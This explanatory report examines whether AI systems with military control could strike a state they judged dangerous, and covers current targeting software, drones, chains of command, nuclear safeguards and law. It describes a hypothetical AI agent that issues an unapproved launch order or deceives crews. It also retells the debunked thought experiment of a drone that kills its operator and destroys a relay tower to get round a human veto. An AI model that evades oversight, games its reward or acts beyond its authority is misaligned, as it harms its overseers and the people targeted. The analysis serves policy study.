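# Would AI systems with military control strike a state they judged dangerous, and could people shut them down?

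## What is the scenario, and what steps does it need?

In the scenario, a government connects an artificial intelligence (AI) system to its satellites, its intelligence files and some of its missile units. The system classifies a neighbouring state as dangerous, and missiles hit that state. Other governments put their forces on alert, the public becomes frightened, and officers and engineers try to switch the system off. No such event has been reported. Some parts of the scenario resemble current military practice, in which armies use AI to find and rank targets. Other parts have occurred only in simulations, and some are supported only by argument. The scenario needs six steps, and the evidence for each is different.

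1. A machine classifies a state as a threat. The classification might be an alarm from a sensor network, a score or a written assessment.
2. The machine favours an attack, in the sense that its output puts attacking ahead of warning, waiting or doing nothing.
3. The machine has authority to attack, or obtains it. Release authority is the recognised power to order the use of a weapon.
4. The machine has working control of weapons: its commands reach launchers, aircraft or drones, and these respond.
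5. People notice the attack and react. Part of this is attribution, which means establishing who or what carried out the attack.
6. People try to shut the machine down, by command, by cutting its power or connections, or by force.

Classifying a state as dangerous and favouring a strike on it are separate steps, because governments often do the first without the second. A state can regard a rival as a threat for fifty years and never bomb it. Authority is also separate from control. A president may have every right to order a launch but need a launch crew, which has no such right, to carry it out. Saying that a machine "favours" a strike, as one might say a chess program favours a move, makes no claim about what, if anything, the machine wants.

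### Terms

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This is in substance the Pentagon's definition, which DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) gives in full, and it includes weapons that an operator can watch and override. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The classification depends on what the operator does and hardly at all on how sophisticated the technology is, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains, so a fairly old weapon can count as autonomous. Israel's Harpy drone, for example, has been able to find and destroy enemy radars since the early 1990s, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* considers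 it arguably autonomous because of that ability.

Specialists often describe the same range by where a human stands in relation to a "loop" of decisions. A human "in the loop" approves each attack, a human "on the loop" watches and can intervene, and a human "out of the loop" does neither. These are working labels, and the Congressional Research Service notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons.

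A decision-support system is software that analyses, ranks or recommends while a human decides. Most military AI is of this kind, according to Messmer's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025), an article for the London policy institute Chatham House. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that sets American policy on autonomous weapons, does not apply to autonomous cyber capabilities or to autonomous systems that are not weapons. Decision-support software that picks out a target and passes it to a pilot may well fall outside it. In June 2026 the White House ordered a revision of the directive within 90 days. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the revision will matter only if it updates the definition of an autonomous weapon.

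A pre-emptive strike hits a state that the attacker believes is about to attack, while a preventive strike hits one that the attacker believes is likely to become a danger later. If a satellite detects crews fuelling missiles, a government may have only minutes or hours to decide on a pre-emptive strike. A preventive strike depends on a longer forecast, such as whether a rival with a new reactor will turn aggressive in ten years. The rival's leaders may not have decided that themselves, and the government doesn't need an immediate answer. Speed can therefore be a reason to let a machine decide on a pre-emptive strike, but it is a poor reason to let one decide on a preventive strike.

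A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word, which lets it answer questions, summarise reports and draft plans. An AI agent is usually a language model with tools, such as a browser, a command line or a messaging account, that let it carry out a task over many steps instead of only describing it. The company Scale AI uses the phrase "agentic warfare" for military systems that plan and execute actions in this way, and Just Security finds it unclear how the Pentagon's definitions would classify them.

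A set of fixed rules attached to a radar could do the classifying in this scenario instead of a language model. Messmer points out that such a system follows the same logic every time, so people can replicate its decisions. Neural networks, which include language models, rely on patterns learned from data, and it is much harder to tell how they reached a particular answer.

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. A strike can happen without loss of control. An AI system that fires only as its instructions allow, and stops when an officer tells it to, is still under control, no matter what it hits.

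### Three routes to a strike

A delegated strike is an attack that a machine carries out under authority people gave it in advance. Suppose a government fears losing its missiles in a surprise attack, so it gives its software standing permission to fire on a neighbour's launchers as soon as sensors show them preparing to fire. The machine does not have to obtain authority or break into anything, because people have already given it permission and connected it to the weapons. It hardly has to favour an attack either, because its instruction has the form "if this, then fire". The outcome depends almost entirely on whether the machine classifies the situation correctly.

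Messmer describes a "nightmare scenario" close to this one, in which a machine selects a target and fires without human oversight, causing an unintended escalation. She considered fully autonomous lethal weapons a relatively remote possibility. Just Security treats them as already real, citing the V2U, a Russian attack drone from 2025 that can reportedly find, choose and hit targets with no link to an operator. That description comes from Ukrainian intelligence, so it calls for some caution. Even if it is accurate, the drone chose only what to hit in a war that people had already decided to fight, against an enemy they had chosen. Letting a machine decide which state to attack would be a far larger step.

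In a recommended strike, a human orders the attack on a machine's advice. For example, a decision-support system might give a 90% probability that a neighbour's troop movements are preparation for an invasion, and a president with an hour to decide might order the bombers to take off. This route does not require the system to disobey anyone. It also skips the steps of gaining authority to release weapons and control over them, because a person makes the decision instead. That person may check the advice very little because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Messmer reports a related concern that the volume of data leaves operators too little time to assess what the software proposes. People could easily switch the system off, but that would not recall the bombers.

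The nearest historical case predates modern AI. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, doubted that the United States would begin a war with only five, knew that the system was new, and did not report an attack. As Messmer recounts, the system had mistaken sunlight passing through clouds for missiles. It had supplied the first thing a recommended strike needs, a false classification, but it had not advised an attack, and Petrov's decision stopped the process at that step.

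An unauthorised strike is an attack that a machine carries out or causes without permission. For example, an AI agent told to make sure that an enemy missile battery never fires could use a headquarters' message system to send a launch order that no officer has approved, and a crew could obey it. This route requires nearly every step. The machine has to classify the target as a threat, favour an attack over staying within its permissions, get around the people who hold release authority, and get its commands to a weapon. It doesn't need a direct connection to the launcher if it can deceive a crew, because causing an attack also counts. This is the only one of the three routes that requires the machine to disobey, and it is the one most people seem to have in mind.

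A recommended strike can become a delegated one without any change in the hardware. Just Security reports that the Altius, a drone sold by the American company Anduril, can run a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target. If a commander drops that requirement, the same drone carries out delegated strikes. The American military seems to expect a move in this direction. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, targeting guidance approved in April 2026 envisages AI initiating actions that humans now initiate, while humans monitor. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

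### Why the number of steps matters

People get to the point of trying to shut the machine down only if the five earlier steps have all happened. Give each of those a 50% chance, purely as a placeholder, and treat them as independent:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.03125, or about 3%.

If each of the five steps has a 50% chance, multiplying them gives the whole sequence a 1 in 32 chance. A scenario can therefore be unlikely even when every step sounds plausible. But this is a bad way to estimate the risk, because the multiplication is valid only if each figure is the chance of a step given that the earlier steps have already happened. People tend to estimate each step by itself, and the steps are probably not independent.

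Haste is the clearest reason the steps might occur together. A government in a hurry may field a classifier it has barely tested, prefer software that recommends action, delegate authority in advance, and connect the software to launchers before anyone has worked out how to disconnect it. Suppose the government is equally likely to be hasty or careful, and each of the four steps leading to the strike has a 90% chance if it is hasty and a 10% chance if it is careful. Each step still has a 50% chance on average, but the chance of all four is half of 0.9⁴ plus half of 0.1⁴, or about 33%. If the fifth step, other people's reaction, stays at 50%, the chance of the whole sequence is about 16%, roughly five times the 3% found by treating all five steps as independent 50% chances.

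The steps can also be negatively correlated. A classifier that raises many false alarms makes the first step more likely, but a government that has seen those alarms may refuse to give the system any authority. In that case, multiplying the steps' separate probabilities overstates the danger.

The result also depends on how the scenario is divided into steps. Splitting "authority" into two steps at 50% each, instead of one, halves the estimate without any new evidence. The routes differ in length too. For a recommended strike, the system must classify the state as dangerous and advise an attack, and a human must accept the advice. Three steps at 50% each give 12.5%, while the four steps of an unauthorised strike give about 6%. Any of the routes would end in an attack, so an estimate that covers only unauthorised strikes leaves out part of the risk, and quite possibly the larger part.

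### Fiction and the 2023 drone story

The popular version of the scenario comes largely from novels and films. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), filmed in 1970 as *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, a president hands the nuclear arsenal to a computer, which uses the missiles to force humanity to obey it. In the film *WarGames* (1983), a teenage hacker gets into an American military supercomputer and starts what he thinks is a game, and the computer tries to launch real missiles to win. In both stories, people have connected the machine to the weapons before anything goes wrong, and neither machine strikes a state because it has judged that state dangerous.

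A false report revived the idea in 2023. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London that May about a simulated drone trained with rewards for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites. A human operator made the final decision on each strike. In his account, the operator's refusals kept the drone from earning rewards, so it killed the operator. When the trainers penalised it for that, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the refusals. Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023) reproduces his account, which had spread widely online from a summary on the Society's website.

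The Air Force said that no such simulation took place. Navy Times' *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023) quotes a 2 June statement in which Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek called the story "a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation". Tuquero's *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation* (2023), written for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, rated the claim false. Hamilton told the Society that he had misspoken, and the Society added a correction saying that the thought experiment came from outside the military. Hamilton did not withdraw the underlying point, saying that the Air Force had never run the experiment and would not need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

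The story is therefore evidence of what one senior test officer found plausible, not of how any drone has behaved. Its reasoning is still worth considering. If a training score rewards destroyed targets and a human veto lowers the score, then penalising one way round the veto may leave others open. But a thought experiment cannot show how often real systems get round a veto. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, says in *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023) that it could not verify every simulation the Air Force or its partners may have run, and that it had no further details of the thought experiment or of where outside the military it originated.

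## How much military force do machines direct today?

Hamilton's drone was hypothetical, but armies use software at every stage of an attack, from finding a target to firing at it. How much they leave to the software varies a good deal. The table compares the American air campaign against Iran in 2026, a Russian drone that killed three people in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia that July, and Phalanx, a gun that protects warships from missiles. The column on the Russian drone follows a reconstruction by Ukrainian investigators, which Russia has not publicly confirmed.

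| Stage | American strikes on Iran | Drone in Zaporizhzhia | Phalanx in automatic mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the enemy | The president | The Russian government | No one; the gun reacts to what flies at the ship |
| Finding | Software sifts sensor data, analysts follow up | Operators pick the place, the drone's camera searches it | Radar |
| Identifying | Software suggests, analysts verify | Software | Software, from speed and course |
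| Ranking | Software ranks, commanders choose | Unknown | Software |
| Recommending | Software proposes a unit, a route and a weapon | No such step | No such step |
| Deciding to fire | A commander | Software | Software, once the crew turns the mode on |
| Aiming | Crews and the weapon's own guidance | Software | Software |

### Targeting in the war against Iran

The American campaign against Iran began on 28 February 2026 at the president's direction, according to the *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) from US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East. CENTCOM claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 by 6 April. Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, has confirmed that his forces used AI, but he named no products. In DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026), he credits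 the tools with cutting some work from hours or days to seconds, and says that humans always make the final decision on what to shoot and when. In Manson's *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (2026), his spokesman, Captain Timothy Hawkins, says that AI screens incoming data and marks "points of interest", while people verify them and select targets through a legal process.

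*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes the main system, the Maven Smart System, based on a talk by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Maven, a product of the American data company Palantir, combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. When an officer picks a target on the screen, Maven works out which friendly unit is best placed to hit it and proposes a line of attack and a munition. The officer can then select the whole package with a click. After the strike, Maven can go through the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. Maven is a decision-support system because it does not give the order to attack, and the attacks that follow from its proposals are recommended strikes.

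Less is certain about what Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic, did inside Maven. Most public information about its part in the war comes from unnamed sources. Two of the Washington Post's sources, cited in News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), said that Maven with Claude generated hundreds of possible targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Manson's sources described Claude as one of several language models in Maven, and as central to the operations. Patricia Brennan, an American air force officer, calls it "an additional reasoning layer" in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026). These accounts don't show which parts of the ranking came from Claude and which from the rest of Maven. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested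 roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but that is also the number of targets the military struck, so the two figures may have been confused. Central Command's figures cover the targets its forces hit, but don't show how many of them the software had proposed first.

A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but that average doesn't show how long officers had to check each target, because many teams work in parallel and planners had prepared much of the list before the war. *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* (Zee News), citing a Bloomberg report, says that preparing a target list used to take staff hours and that Maven helped compress much of that work into minutes. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval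 may not be enough to keep control of such a process.

The worst known error came on the first day, when two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a school in the southern city of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, about 120 of them children, and Iranian state media reports a higher figure. The details come from officials who spoke anonymously, because the Pentagon had still not released its findings in late November (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) reports that an analyst noticed changes there as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system with no link to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a military facility.

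Accounts differ on the software's part in the strike. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, which also relays Bloomberg's reporting, cites officials who say that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir answered that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. CNN's sources, cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, say that alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform prompted staff to re-verify old intelligence, but staff ignored them for "expediency". The first account suggests that the software gave no warning, while the second says that staff ignored its warnings. Both could be true if the sources mean different programs. In neither account did a machine order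 the strike, and The New Indian Express makes the same point about the reporting as a whole.

Maven's accuracy is also unclear. In Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times cites, Maven was about 60% accurate at identifying objects, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. According to Klare, Claude was added to Maven only in late 2024, so these figures may not describe the version used in war.

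According to The Washington Institute, Israel has used comparable software for years, including the programs Gospel and Lavender. The Israeli military's account of who decides closely resembles the American one. In Outlook India's (2026) summary of that account, analysts identify targets, authorised officers approve them and commanders decide whether to strike.

### Drones in Ukraine

With most AI-equipped drones in Ukraine, an operator chooses the target and software takes over only for the last part of the flight, when jamming is most likely to cut the radio link. Ukraine's newer interceptor drones are more automated, but the defence ministry says an operator still selects the incoming aircraft and gives the command to engage.

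The drone that hit Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 seems to have gone further and chosen its exact target itself. It dived towards a petrol station, struck the wall of a neighbouring building and exploded. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) relays a New York Times investigation that drew on Ukrainian officers, drone experts and people who had examined the wreckage. They concluded that operators sent the drone to the petrol station and its software then chose what to hit there, probably propane tanks.

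*Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, sets out several pieces of evidence for the conclusion, some stronger than others. Investigators found no antenna for remote control, which proves little by itself because a drone on a pre-programmed route does not need one either. Reporters saw small Nvidia computers inside two drones that had failed to explode in earlier attacks, and Nvidia confirmed that a photographed unit was its product. This establishes the hardware but does not show how the drone chose its target. The best evidence is an unencrypted module from which Ukrainian specialists read stored terrain images and code. They say the code shows training to recognise and attack particular objects, including propane tanks. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, said that if the findings hold, this is the first documented case of a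 Russian drone of this kind killing civilians.

Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) both loosely called the drone fully autonomous. By the investigators' account, it was an autonomous weapon, but people had chosen the city and the petrol station, and the software chose only among the things its camera could see in one small area.

Ukraine may have done something similar. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* repeats a claim by the Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy that ten drones lost their communications link and then used onboard AI to find and attack targets, reportedly killing Russian soldiers. The report surfaced in June 2026. The evidence is much weaker than for Zaporizhzhia, because a developer has an interest in telling such a story and the article cites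 no wreckage or official confirmation.

The main practical reason to build these machines is that they can resist jamming. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports that the V2U, the Russian drone that Ukrainian intelligence described in 2025, navigates by comparing live camera images with stored photographs of the terrain, so jamming satellite navigation does not stop it. A drone that can also choose its own target does not need a radio link to an operator either. Not every manufacturer thinks automatic targeting is worth having yet. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian developer, told Air Force Times that it catches less than half of the targets because they are all camouflaged.

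### Automatic defences

Navies and air defence units have let machines decide when to fire for decades, and the evidence for this is mostly official and public. The Phalanx naval gun system entered American service in 1980. Its radar searches for objects near the ship, and its computer checks whether their speed and course match those of an incoming missile. In automatic mode, it then aims and fires without further command. A missile flying at the speed of sound covers five kilometres in about 15 seconds, so a crew has very little time to discuss whether to fire.

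Aegis, the system that links radar to missiles on American cruisers and destroyers, lets its crew choose how much to automate. The crew can make every launch decision itself, or set rules in advance so that the system fires at anything that meets them unless someone intervenes. Patriot, a ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles, also has an automatic mode.

Patriot's record shows how a recommended strike can go wrong. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado jet, killing its crew of two, and an American navy fighter, killing the pilot. The British inquiry into the first case found that the system had classified the Tornado as a missile homing in on the battery's radar. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. Although the weapon could fire by itself, in this case the crew accepted its false classification and fired.

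Human control has also failed to prevent a mistaken attack when the machine's tracking was correct. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, a cruiser with Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. O'Connor notes that investigations attributed this to errors by overwhelmed personnel. The navy's own inquiry found that Aegis had correctly tracked the aircraft as climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them.

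Automatic defences are the closest thing in military service to delegating a strike to a machine. The danger stays small because the firing rule covers only objects already flying towards the defender, within the range of one ship or battery, and because the crew can turn the automatic mode off. Software with a rule for firing at launchers on a neighbour's soil might look similar, but a false alarm would start a war.

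### Limits that developers set

Companies that make language models also restrict what armies may do with them, though several have relaxed their rules. In January 2024 OpenAI removed a general ban on military use from its policies, and in February 2025 Google dropped a pledge to keep its AI out of weapons. Anthropic supplied the Pentagon but kept its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Manson reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports lethal American operations within those limits. His stated objection is to using AI in fully autonomous weapons before the technology is reliable.

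The two sides failed to agree on terms in late February 2026. Hours before the bombing of Iran began, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, calling the company an "out-of-control, Radical Left AI company". Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, declared it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier's products from defence contracts, and Anthropic sued.

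The Pentagon argued in court that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. Its evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms of use, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Anthropic denied being a supply-chain risk. It argued that the law required malicious intent, which Hegseth had not found, and that his decision violated its rights to free speech and due process, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

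In August a California court struck down the designation under one statute and found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under a second statute, which defines risk more broadly. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority found it sufficient that Claude's training could constrain military operations, even if Anthropic could not access the model after delivery. Anthropic has challenged that ruling.

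The Pentagon worried about a machine that would not act when told to, which is almost the reverse of the scenario. The dispute also suggests that a developer's limits are a fairly weak safeguard. They consist of contract terms and a trained tendency to refuse, and a government that dislikes them can change supplier. Klare reports that the Pentagon has recruited OpenAI and others to take over Anthropic's role. Meanwhile, the military kept using Claude against Iran, and one of the Washington Post's sources said the administration could invoke legal powers to keep access if Anthropic tried to cut it off.

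### From choosing a target to choosing a war

Maven, the Zaporizhzhia drone and the V2U were used only for targeting, against an enemy that people had chosen. Choosing the enemy would be a different kind of task. A drone's software compares camera images with patterns it learned from thousands of pictures of trucks or fuel tanks. Nobody has thousands of comparable examples of states that were about to become dangerous, and a commander cannot check such a judgement from a photograph.

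An order to attack a state also needs a goal. Maven can rank radar stations by importance without determining what destroying them would accomplish. O'Connor cites Axios's sources as saying that by July Cooper had told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. Iran was still attacking American forces in late November. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory.

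Present systems perhaps come closest to influencing the decision to go to war when they draw up target lists. The Washington Post reported that Maven was generating and ranking targets while the attack on Iran was still only a possibility. It did not report that Maven or Claude advised Trump to attack. But a president may find it easier to order a war with a long list of targets, coordinates and assigned weapons in hand than if staff needed weeks to draw one up. Software can have that effect without classifying any state as a threat.

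## Who may order an attack on a state, and could a machine?

Maven could display many targets, but the president gave the order to bomb Iran. No government has publicly given a machine the power to issue an order like that, though little binding law would prevent it. Most of the obstacles are policies, which a government can rewrite, and the people who have to pass on and carry out an order. The US chain of command is a convenient example because the United States has published a good deal about its procedures.

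### From the president to the launcher

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and makes the president commander-in-chief. Congress last declared war in 1942, and presidents have ordered many attacks since then without asking it first. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a president has to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, and withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress authorises the operation. The president can take up to 30 more days if a safe withdrawal requires it. A missile strike can be over in an hour, well before any of these deadlines.

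The president's order goes to the secretary of defence and then to a combatant commander, the senior officer in charge of a region such as the Middle East. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest-ranking officer, usually transmits the order but does not command the forces. The combatant commander's staff turns the order into missions and sends them to ships, squadrons and batteries over secure networks. On a destroyer, sailors load a route and a target into a Tomahawk missile, and the captain gives permission to fire.

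| Link | What people do now | What a machine would need |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to attack | The president decides, with or without Congress | Legal authority, given in advance |
| Order to the forces | The secretary of defence directs a combatant commander | A recognised place in the chain, or the credentials of someone who has one |
| Transmission | Staff send missions over secure networks | Access to those networks |
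| Authentication | Recipients check that the order is genuine | Valid codes |
| Firing | Crews prepare and launch the weapon | Crews willing to obey, or a weapon that fires on an electronic command |
| Nuclear release | Pairs of officers act together and enter unlocking codes | The codes, and several obedient people |

The machine would have to obtain the things in the right-hand column on its own only if the strike were unauthorised. Whether AI systems can do that is a separate question.

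No court seems to have ruled on whether a president could lawfully give a machine advance permission to attack. Commanders already have a limited form of such permission. Under the American military's standing rules of engagement, a unit's commander can use force against someone who attacks the unit or shows hostile intent, without first asking Washington. A government lawyer could argue that a president who writes a firing rule into software has given the order early, and that the machine has no more authority than a timed fuse. But a fuse does not judge whether a neighbour is about to attack. If software makes that judgement, no person has decided that this particular attack is necessary, and the Constitution leaves that decision to elected people. The fuse comparison is therefore fairly persuasive for a narrow rule, such as firing at a launcher that has just fired, but much less persuasive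 for an instruction to attack whichever state becomes dangerous.

### Nuclear orders

The president alone can order the use of American nuclear weapons. No law requires the agreement of Congress, the secretary of defence or anyone else, although a president with enough time would normally consult advisers. A military aide who stays near the president carries a briefcase with the attack options, and the president carries a card with identification codes. To order a launch, the president contacts the Pentagon's command centre or one of its backups. An officer there confirms the president's identity by reading out a challenge, to which the president gives the matching reply from the card. This check doesn't cover whether the president has a good reason for the order.

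The command centre then sends a short coded message to the launch crews. It contains the chosen plan, the time of launch and the codes the crews need to unlock the weapons. The crews compare part of the message with codes they keep in a safe. If the two match, they treat the order as genuine.

Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or its launch controls. In an underground launch centre for Minuteman missiles, two officers have to turn their keys at the same moment. Five of these centres control a squadron of 50 missiles, and two of them are enough to launch the missiles. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer who spent decades studying nuclear command, pointed out that the other three crews could not stop a launch by refusing. A false order that looked genuine would therefore lead to a launch if four of the ten officers obeyed it.

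Many American nuclear weapons also have a permissive action link, a lock that keeps the weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. President Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons in Europe in 1962, partly because officials feared that an ally or a disobedient officer might use one of the weapons. For submarine missiles, the launch order instead contains the combination to an onboard safe, which holds a key the crew needs.

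Codes and locks stop people who have no authority to launch. They are less useful against a machine that already has the codes, because an underground launch crew sees only the message and cannot tell who or what wrote it. Crews also have little chance to question the decision behind an order. In 1973 Harold Hering, an air force major training as a launch officer, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The air force took him off the course and later discharged him. American officers have a duty to refuse a clearly illegal order, but an officer with a minute or two and no information about the crisis would struggle to recognise one.

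Conventional weapons have fewer safeguards of this kind. A cruise missile with a conventional warhead has no permissive action link, and a drone may have no crew near it. A machine could therefore start a conventional war far more easily than a nuclear one, though the first could lead to the second if the state it attacked had nuclear weapons.

### Striking first under international law

The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against each other, except with the Security Council's authorisation or in self-defence. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". On a strict reading, a state that expects an attack has to wait until it begins. Many governments and lawyers accept an earlier response if the attack is imminent. They usually trace that idea to the dispute over the Caroline, an American steamboat that British forces destroyed in 1837.

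In December 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River from Canada and destroyed the *Caroline*, an American vessel that was supplying Canadian rebels. Britain claimed self-defence. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, replied that Britain had to show a need that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The British envoy accepted the principle but maintained that the raid had met it. Lawyers still use Webster's formula as the standard of imminence, and also require the response to be proportionate.

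The main dispute is over how broadly to define an imminent attack. After the September 2001 attacks, George W. Bush's administration argued in its national security strategy that the definition had to change, because terrorists and hostile states could use weapons of mass destruction without visibly preparing an invasion. In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed judging imminence by several factors, including how probable an attack is, how much harm it would do and whether there will be another chance to prevent it. Under this approach, an attack can count as imminent even if nobody knows when or where it will come. Critics object that a government can use these factors to describe almost any rival as an imminent threat.

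Most states reject preventive strikes. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, it argued that Iraq would otherwise be able to build nuclear weapons within a few years. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack. In 2004 a panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General accepted action against an imminent attack but concluded that a state with evidence of a more distant danger should take that evidence to the Security Council.

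A machine that classifies a state as dangerous and strikes it would usually be carrying out a preventive attack, so the strike would probably be illegal whether a person or a machine ordered it. Under Webster's formula, the case for a pre-emptive strike is strongest when there is no time to deliberate, which is also when a government is most tempted to leave the decision to software. But the government would still have to show that an attack was imminent. Article 51 requires it to report its action to the Security Council immediately, and a score from a neural network would be weak evidence if nobody could explain how the network produced it.

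The UN Charter binds every member, and a state cannot escape responsibility by saying that its software made the choice. However, each of the five permanent members of the Security Council, all of which have nuclear weapons, can veto enforcement action against itself.

### American rules on machines

Pentagon Directive 3000.09 does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon has never defined "appropriate" precisely. According to Just Security, the American mission to the UN defended this vagueness in 2016 by arguing that the right level of judgement varies with the situation. The standard does not require an operator to control the weapon constantly. Just Security interprets the directive as not currently authorising any offensive fully autonomous weapon, but adds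 that the Pentagon has not directly said that it uses none.

A group of senior officials must generally approve a new autonomous weapon before development begins and again before the military fields it. Some defensive systems, such as Phalanx, are exempt. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review for an urgent military need, which makes it easiest to set aside in a crisis, but a legal review is still required.

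The directive binds the Pentagon's own staff, and the Pentagon can change it. A December 2023 statute requires the department to tell Congress about changes but does not give Congress a veto over them. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, ordered the current revision and a review every year after that. The purposes the White House listed include adopting AI systems that "respect the chain of command". The revision was due 90 days later, on 3 September. Officials were still working on it late that month, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian summary of a Washington Post investigation.

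The June memorandum may also have removed a stricter rule about nuclear weapons. Guidance accompanying President Biden's National Security Memorandum-25 of October 2024 barred agencies from using AI to remove humans from actions critical to a president's decisions on nuclear use. The law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, confirms that the new memorandum rescinds Biden's, and ExecutiveGov reports that the associated guidance was also rescinded. If that includes the nuclear rule, the ban is no longer executive policy.

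Congress has legislated on the subject, though rather weakly. A section of the annual defence act that Biden signed in December 2024 makes it American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's nuclear decision. The section contains no penalty, and it deals more with how the forces carry out the president's decision than with the analysis that leads to it. A bill introduced in 2023 would have gone further by barring federal money for any nuclear launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control, but it did not become law. In 2026 a Senate panel approved new provisions on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). These have no legal force until both chambers pass them and the president signs them, or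 Congress overrides a veto.

In September 2026 the Pentagon announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* describes its job as building autonomous and robotic systems and providing them to the rest of the military. The command therefore gives the military more autonomous weapons without changing who can order an attack.

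### Pledges about nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024 Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the two governments had said so together. The statement is not a treaty, and it did not define control or provide any way to check whether either side complied.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) counts seven of the nine nuclear-armed states as having promised, "in some form", to leave the decision on nuclear use to people: the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan. The other two are Israel and North Korea. Israel does not officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons, and it could hardly make such a promise without admitting that it has them.

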